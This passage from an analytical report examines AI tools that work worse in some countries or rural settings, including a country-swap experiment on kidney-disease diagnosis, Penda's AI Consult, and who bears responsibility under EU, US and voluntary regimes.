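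The comparison covers 156 people whom both models had classified correctly when the record named Bangladesh, 65 of whom had the disease. Qwen3 still identified all 65 when the record named India, Pakistan or China. It identified 57 with Sri Lanka or France, 51 with Afghanistan, and 50 with Norway or Iceland. Mistral never missed more than two, but when the record named the United Arab Emirates, it diagnosed the disease in 20 of the 91 people who didn't have it.

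These changes didn't match how common kidney disease is in each country, which could have been a reasonable basis for them. Kidney disease is relatively common in Tonga and Mauritius, for example, but Qwen3 found fewer cases when the record named either country.

Munira and Kabir kept only the people whom both models had classified correctly when they were described as Bangladeshis, so changing the country could lower the score but not raise it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models work better for Bangladeshis than for Norwegians. Some of these people were probably borderline cases, and another small change to the wording might have affected them just as much. The records also left out the standard measures of kidney function, so the models had to rely on clues such as age, diabetes and anaemia.

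With the correct country in the record, at least one of the two models was wrong about 128 of the 284 people (45%), which is at least as worrying as the results after the country was changed. Both models are much smaller than GPT-4o, so this is weak evidence of AI Consult's accuracy. But clinics that can't pay for a commercial service may have to rely on small free models.

Penda could also use Munira and Kabir's method to validate the model locally with little work. Its prompt includes information about Kenya, so Penda could replace the country's name with another, run stored notes through the model, and see which alerts change. A physician would then have to review only those alerts.

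### The care patients would otherwise get

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For most Penda patients, the realistic alternative to a clinical officer with AI Consult is a clinical officer without it. Comparing the tool with an experienced doctor would show its mistakes but not the clinical officers' mistakes it prevents.

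An imperfect tool can be worth using if patients do better with it than without it. In the randomised trial, physicians considered about 4% of the red alerts they reviewed unsafe or inappropriate. Patients could still be better off overall, because officers make many mistakes without the tool. In the 2024 visits, reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the officers' first notes.

But a tool doesn't necessarily improve care just because existing care is poor. In Kano, most of the health workers' plans contained errors, and the model removed hardly any of them. A clinic's low standard of care or lack of a doctor also doesn't excuse faults that are easy to fix. Adding a sentence about Nairobi's altitude to the prompt, for example, might be enough to prevent false alarms about oxygen levels.

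Another alternative is to hire more doctors. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one physician to a public clinic improved care and patients' outcomes. Nobody has shown that AI Consult improves outcomes, but it is much cheaper. At 4 cents per patient, using GPT-4o for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits would cost $16,000, far too little to employ a doctor at each of its 16 clinics.

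That figure leaves out engineering, coaching and clinicians' time. In the first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At those rates, a clinician using the tool could see about 29 patients in eight hours instead of 37, and a full comparison would include the patients who had to wait or go elsewhere. The randomised trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may have been temporary.

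The comparison would be different in a rural public clinic. Penda's clinics have laboratories, pharmacies and regular audits. A clinic without these may have more errors to prevent, but an alert recommending a blood test is useless if nobody can do the test. The studies of patients in Nairobi and Kano both took place in private urban clinics, so there is least evidence about the places with the weakest care, where there is most reason to try such a tool.

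## Who is responsible when a system works worse in some places

When software works worse in a clinic than where its developer tested it, the developer, the clinic, the regulator that allowed the sale and the public body that paid could each have done something about it. European law puts most of the duty on the developer, but only for the places where the developer intends people to use the system. The main rules start in December 2027 at the earliest. American law has no general rule against a system working worse in one region than in another.

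### A city-tested tool in a rural clinic

Suppose a vendor tests software that reads chest X-rays in three large city hospitals, where it finds 92% of the people with a lung disease. The vendor then sells it to a rural clinic with an older X-ray machine, where it finds only 75%. Of the 2,000 people the clinic X-rays each year, 40 have the disease, and the software misses 10 of them, about 7 more than it would at the city rate. The staff don't notice, because those patients go home with a clear result.

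The vendor can discover this more easily than anyone else. The clinic sees so few cases that it would need almost two years to measure the software's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, but a study at ten similar clinics would take little more than two months. The vendor also knows what is in its training data, can retrain the model and profits from the sale. But it doesn't run the clinic. If nobody maintains the X-ray machine, better training data may not help, and a vendor that was responsible for every customer's equipment would have to inspect all of it.

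The clinic can replace the machine, choose a different threshold or stop using the software. WHO relies on operators when it advises tuberculosis programmes to set their own thresholds, and in Nairobi, Penda's own coaching seems to have mattered as much as the model. But a duty to run a proper validation study would fall on the organisations least able to carry it out. American hospitals with thin margins were already among the least likely to test their models. Making the clinic legally responsible might mainly allow the vendor to shift blame onto it.

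A regulator can require rural test results from every vendor before it sells a product, so that a vendor that pays for the tests doesn't lose business to a cheaper competitor that skipped them. But regulators usually approve a product for a whole country, and they can't foresee how it will work in each clinic or after each update. Countries with small agencies often rely on approvals from richer countries, but those approvals are weak evidence of how a product will work in their own clinics.

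A health ministry that buys for hundreds of clinics has more leverage than any one of them. It can refuse to pay until the vendor shows results from similar places, or it can fund a study to get those results. But these buyers are often under pressure to choose the lowest price, and their contracts don't protect patients at private clinics.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In this example, that would usually make the vendor responsible for cases missed because patients were unlike those in its tests, and the clinic responsible for cases missed because it neglected the machine. But nobody knows which of these problems caused the missed cases until someone has done the study. This is a good reason to require the vendor to test before the sale, whoever pays for the harm afterwards.

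### Local data under the EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act puts detailed duties on "providers", who develop and sell AI systems, and lighter ones on "deployers", who use them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the text as amended in July 2026. The amendments postponed the duties but left the provisions on local data and stated limits unchanged.

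Under Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act, the data used to train and test a high-risk system must take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the provider intends it to be used, but only as far as the system's intended purpose requires. Data from Madrid may be enough for software that works the same everywhere, but X-ray software whose performance varies with the machine and the patients would need data from places like the clinics that will use it.

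The provider defines the intended purpose, so the vendor could try to avoid the duty by labelling the software "for large hospitals". This would work only if the vendor also sold the software that way, because the Act's definition of intended purpose covers promotional material and sales statements as well as the instructions. A vendor whose sales staff had recommended the software to rural clinics would struggle to argue that it never intended them to use it. Article 9 also requires providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

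Article 42(1) requires authorities to presume that a system complies with Article 10(4) if its provider has trained and tested it on data that reflect the intended setting. A vendor that added a rural test without any rural training data would not get this presumption, though it could still try to prove compliance another way.

The presumption depends on where the data came from, not on how well the system performed. Software trained and tested on rural X-rays would benefit from it even if it found only 75% of cases. Article 15 separately requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it sets no number and doesn't require the same accuracy everywhere. It is also unclear how local the data must be. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, repeats the list of settings but doesn't specify whether rural France and rural Bulgaria are one setting or two.

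Article 13 requires the provider to give the buyer instructions that state the accuracy found in testing and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. If the vendor knew or could foresee that older machines lower the software's accuracy, it would have to disclose this. It must also report performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate", but the article doesn't require results by region.

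Article 26 requires the clinic to follow the instructions, monitor the system and ensure that any input data it controls are suitable. If there is reason to think the system is putting people at risk, the clinic must stop using it and notify the vendor and the authorities. These duties are reasonable for a small clinic, but it could fulfill them all and still have no way of knowing about the seven extra missed patients.

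### Later dates and systems outside the Act

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the amending law to 27 July 2026. The law moved the start of the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. Several systems described in earlier sections fall outside the duties altogether.

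| System | Position under the AI Act | Start of duties on local data |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency | High-risk, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Eye-screening and tuberculosis software | High-risk if device law requires an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Robotaxis | Left mainly to vehicle law | – |
| Speech recognition and chatbots | Not high-risk unless sold for a listed use, such as sorting emergency calls | – |

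Medical devices may also become exempt from most of the duties before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to the part of the Act that now covers vehicles, where the Act would apply to them only to a limited extent, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The July amendments did not do this, but Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) expects the question to return in the revision of EU device law. The change is meant to spare manufacturers from proving the same thing under two laws, which would reduce paperwork. But a simple transfer would also remove the provision that matters most here, because device law has no equally explicit rule on data from the geographical setting where a device is used.

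The Act also covers any provider that sells a system in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and providers outside the EU whose system's output people use there. A company in Munich that built tuberculosis software only for clinics in Uganda would probably not have to meet the high-risk duties, because the software would never be on the European market. If the company also sold it in Germany, its data would have to suit German clinics, but the Act would still not directly protect Ugandan patients. Ugandan buyers could benefit by asking for the instructions that the company had to write for its German customers.

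### What an injured patient must show

The AI Act sets rules for companies but doesn't give an injured patient a claim for compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, does, by making manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and covers software, except free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside any business.

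Under *Directive 2024/2853*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. A vendor of X-ray software can easily foresee that a clinic will use it on an older machine. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its articles, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the vendor couldn't avoid liability just by warning that accuracy may be lower in rural clinics. Manufacturers aren't responsible for a bad internet connection, but a product that needs a connection and becomes unsafe when it drops can be defective, which matters for clinics that send images to a remote server.

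The harder question is how much accuracy a rural patient is entitled to expect. A court could compare the software's 75% with the 92% from the city hospitals, or with the accuracy of the doctor who would otherwise have read the X-ray. If local doctors find only half of cases, software that finds 75% may not be defective. The recitals refer to the expectations of "the public at large", which supports a common standard, but the directive doesn't explicitly require equal performance between places.

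The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. In the example, the software misses 10 patients a year and would have missed about 3 of them even at its city accuracy. The chance that its lower rural accuracy caused any one of these misses is therefore roughly 70%, assuming that the clinic's machine only adds to the errors the software makes anyway. If the software had found 86% of cases at the clinic, the chance would be only about 43%. Across 100 such clinics, this smaller accuracy gap would still add about 240 missed patients a year, but on these figures none of them could show that it probably caused their own missed diagnosis.

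The directive eases this burden. If the patient presents a plausible case, the vendor must disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test results by site. A court presumes a defect if the vendor refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The AI Act's rule on local data could count as such a rule from August 2028, so postponing the Act also postpones this help for patients. When a case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The vendor can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

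One of the vendor's defences is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be weak in the example, because an ordinary study at ten clinics would have revealed the problem. The vendor also can't limit what it owes the patient through a contract with the clinic, or pay the patient less because the clinic was partly at fault.

The directive doesn't cover purely economic losses, such as a day's pay lost travelling to a specialist because software rejected a usable photograph. Discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability either. The directive also applies only to the European market, so it would not help a patient in Thailand or Kenya.

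Coverage within Europe is uneven too, because each country must write the directive into its own law. LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025, since updated) reports that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August 2026. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Until Austria passes its law, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a company. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a group representing businesses fears more lawsuits if countries apply the presumptions inconsistently.

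The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to sue a careless developer or operator and could have covered discrimination. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

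The new directive already covers the charger and software that injures someone in a similar way. Withdrawing the proposal left a gap for harm without injury and for harm caused by clinics or other operators that use a good product badly. The centre-right argument is also weaker than it looks, since the AI Act provides no compensation and its high-risk duties haven't started. But new rules would bring costs for operators as well as developers, and a rural clinic that feared lawsuits might not use AI at all. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview with the Italian Socialist MEP Brando Benifei, also raises the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain.

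### Region and race in American law

American civil rights law protects people from discrimination on grounds such as race and national origin, but not region or income. In *Salsburg v. Maryland* (1954), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires equality between persons rather than between areas. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), it upheld a Texas school funding system that gave poor districts less money per pupil. Both cases concerned governments, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection doesn't bind private companies.

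A regional gap can still come under civil rights law if it closely follows race or language. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibit racial discrimination by healthcare providers that receive federal money, as most hospitals do. If the clinic in the example were in a mostly Black county in Mississippi, its patients could argue that the software gave them worse care because of their race. Patients at an identical clinic in a mostly white county in West Virginia could not make that argument, even if the software missed just as many of them.

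The patients in Mississippi would also find it hard to win a lawsuit. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals have been able to sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, and a vendor that never considered rural clinics didn't intend to harm anyone because of race. Federal agencies could act on unequal effects alone, but a 2025 executive order directed them to avoid doing so as far as possible. That December, the Justice Department removed the provisions on unequal effects from its Title VI regulations.

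A 2024 rule under Section 1557 dealt with software more directly. It required healthcare providers, rather than vendors, to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, national origin and similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rule is poorly suited to X-ray software, which may use none of these characteristics as inputs and still work badly for the people in one county.

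Language is more closely linked to national origin. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled against San Francisco's schools for teaching Chinese-speaking pupils in English without extra help. A hospital relying on speech recognition that fails for Haitian Creole speakers might face a similar complaint, although *Sandoval* rejected part of *Lau*'s reasoning.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses the problem through its expectations for test data. In 2021, it and the Canadian and British regulators published principles that call for data representative of the intended patients. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends that companies show this in their applications and report results for relevant subgroups. Guidance isn't binding, but the FDA is likely to question a company that ignores it. However, a vendor could draw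 all its test patients from city hospitals and still have the right mix of ages and races. The results might then represent the country's population but be misleading about how well the device works in a clinic with an older machine.

Vehicle regulators rely more on action after a product is on the road. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. A defect can qualify even if it appears only in some places. NHTSA has accepted recalls limited to states that salt their roads in winter, where parts rust faster. In 2014 carmakers limited some recalls of Takata airbags, which could explode, to hot and humid places such as Florida and Puerto Rico. They later had to extend those recalls across the country.

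The Takata case shows that treating a regional defect as a local matter is risky, because cars move and the danger may just take longer to appear elsewhere. Waymo's flood recall covered every affected car from the start, which was easier because the company owned them all. But a recall can only make cars safer where they already drive. NHTSA has no power to make a company serve a town it considers too wet, too snowy or too small.

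### The promises made in New Delhi

Voluntary commitments could in principle cover the languages and countries that these laws leave out. On 19 February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, India's IT minister announced that leading AI companies had made commitments on studying real-world use and multilingual evaluation, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). The Indian participants included BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Soket and Sarvam, whose speech recogniser did well in the Indian tests (IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*).

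The commitment on evaluation aims to make AI systems effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The other commitment involves sharing anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI. The two could be useful together. For example, if usage data showed many people asking for help in Bhojpuri, companies would know that errors in Bhojpuri mattered.

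*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) welcomed the promise of multilingual evaluation as the first of its kind and the result of years of research and advocacy, but noted that it is not binding. The promise also requires only testing, not any particular result. A company could test a recogniser on Maithili, find that it gets 60% of the words wrong, and sell it unchanged without breaking the promise.

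There is little public evidence so far that the commitment has changed what companies do. Sarvam helped produce the Vimarsha benchmark, but work on that scale takes a long time, so the summit is unlikely to have prompted it. Developers' own reports would be better evidence. Before the summit, their average grade for reporting unequal performance in the study by Reuel and colleagues had never risen above 1 out of 3. That grade should rise if the companies are keeping their promise, and anyone could repeat the study to check.

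### Equal performance, a minimum or published results

People who agree that regional gaps are a problem still disagree about the remedy. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time in cities and 80% of the time in villages. A law could require equal accuracy in both, set a minimum of 85% everywhere, or only make the developer publish both figures. The table shows how the developer's possible responses would fare under each of these laws.

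| Response | Cities | Villages | Gap | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 95% | 80% | 15 points | No |
| Improve the system generally | 98% | 84% | 14 points | No |
| Collect data from villages | 95% | 88% | 7 points | Yes |
| Make the city version worse | 80% | 80% | None | No |
| Stop serving villages | 95% | – | None measured | Yes |

The case for equal performance is strongest for public services. Villagers pay taxes for the same health system as people in cities, and they often have fewer doctors to correct the software's mistakes. But a rule that only required closing the gap could be met by making the city version worse, which helps nobody. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. Equal performance may also be impossible for reasons that developers can't control. For example, tuberculosis is harder to see on the X-rays of people with HIV,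 so detection software will probably do worse where HIV is common, however much local data it has.

A minimum standard avoids levelling down and directs effort to the places with the worst results, but the number is hard to choose. If village nurses working alone find 60% of cases, a minimum of 85% would take away software that finds 80%, and 20 more people in every 100 with the disease would go undiagnosed. A minimum could instead require the software to do better than the care patients would otherwise get. That would protect them from useless tools, but it would also accept worse software wherever existing care is worse, which is what supporters of equality object to.

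Publishing results by region is cheaper and leaves the decision to buyers. A ministry could choose the vendor with the best rural results, and a clinic could learn that it needed a different threshold. The published figures would have to include images the system rejected and places it doesn't serve, and figures from small clinics would be imprecise. Publication also does little for a clinic with only one product available.

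### Whether strict duties would drive companies away

The main practical objection to strict duties, shown in the last row of the table, is that a company can comply with almost any rule about performance in villages by withdrawing from them. In the earlier example, the sputum tests needed to set a tuberculosis threshold cost about $90,000 where 2% of people had the disease. A vendor that earns $1,000 a year from each rural clinic and sells each version for three years would need 30 similar clinics to recover that amount. A large company might manage this, while a small local developer might give up, even if its product suited the area better. Gulamali and colleagues have a similar fear about small American hospitals.

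One reply is that companies already avoid unprofitable places, even without a law on regional performance. Amazon's transcription service leaves out Maithili, and robotaxis have avoided most rural areas. Dropping the duties would therefore not bring these services to everyone. This is true, but the duties could still drive a company out of places where it earns just enough to stay.

Governments can also reduce the cost of testing. A ministry that wants the software can pay for one study that covers many similar clinics. American telephone companies already pay into a fund that subsidises service in rural areas, where lines cost more than customers can pay. A similar charge on AI vendors could pay for rural testing, so that a company would gain nothing by leaving those areas. City customers would probably pay slightly more, as they do for telephones.

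Withdrawal also matters less for some tools than for others. Losing eye-screening software would hurt a province with few specialists far more than losing an unproven sepsis alert would hurt a hospital. A regulator that treated both the same way would be too strict with one or too lenient with the other, so the strictest duties make most sense for tools whose errors are dangerous and whose benefits are unproven.

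The objection is weakest against a duty to disclose what a vendor already knows. Even a vendor that has not paid for tests in rural clinics can say so at almost no cost. If the vendor in the example had stated on the first page of its instructions that it had tested the software only in three large city hospitals, the clinic could have asked for rural results or arranged a second reading of its X-rays before sending anyone home.
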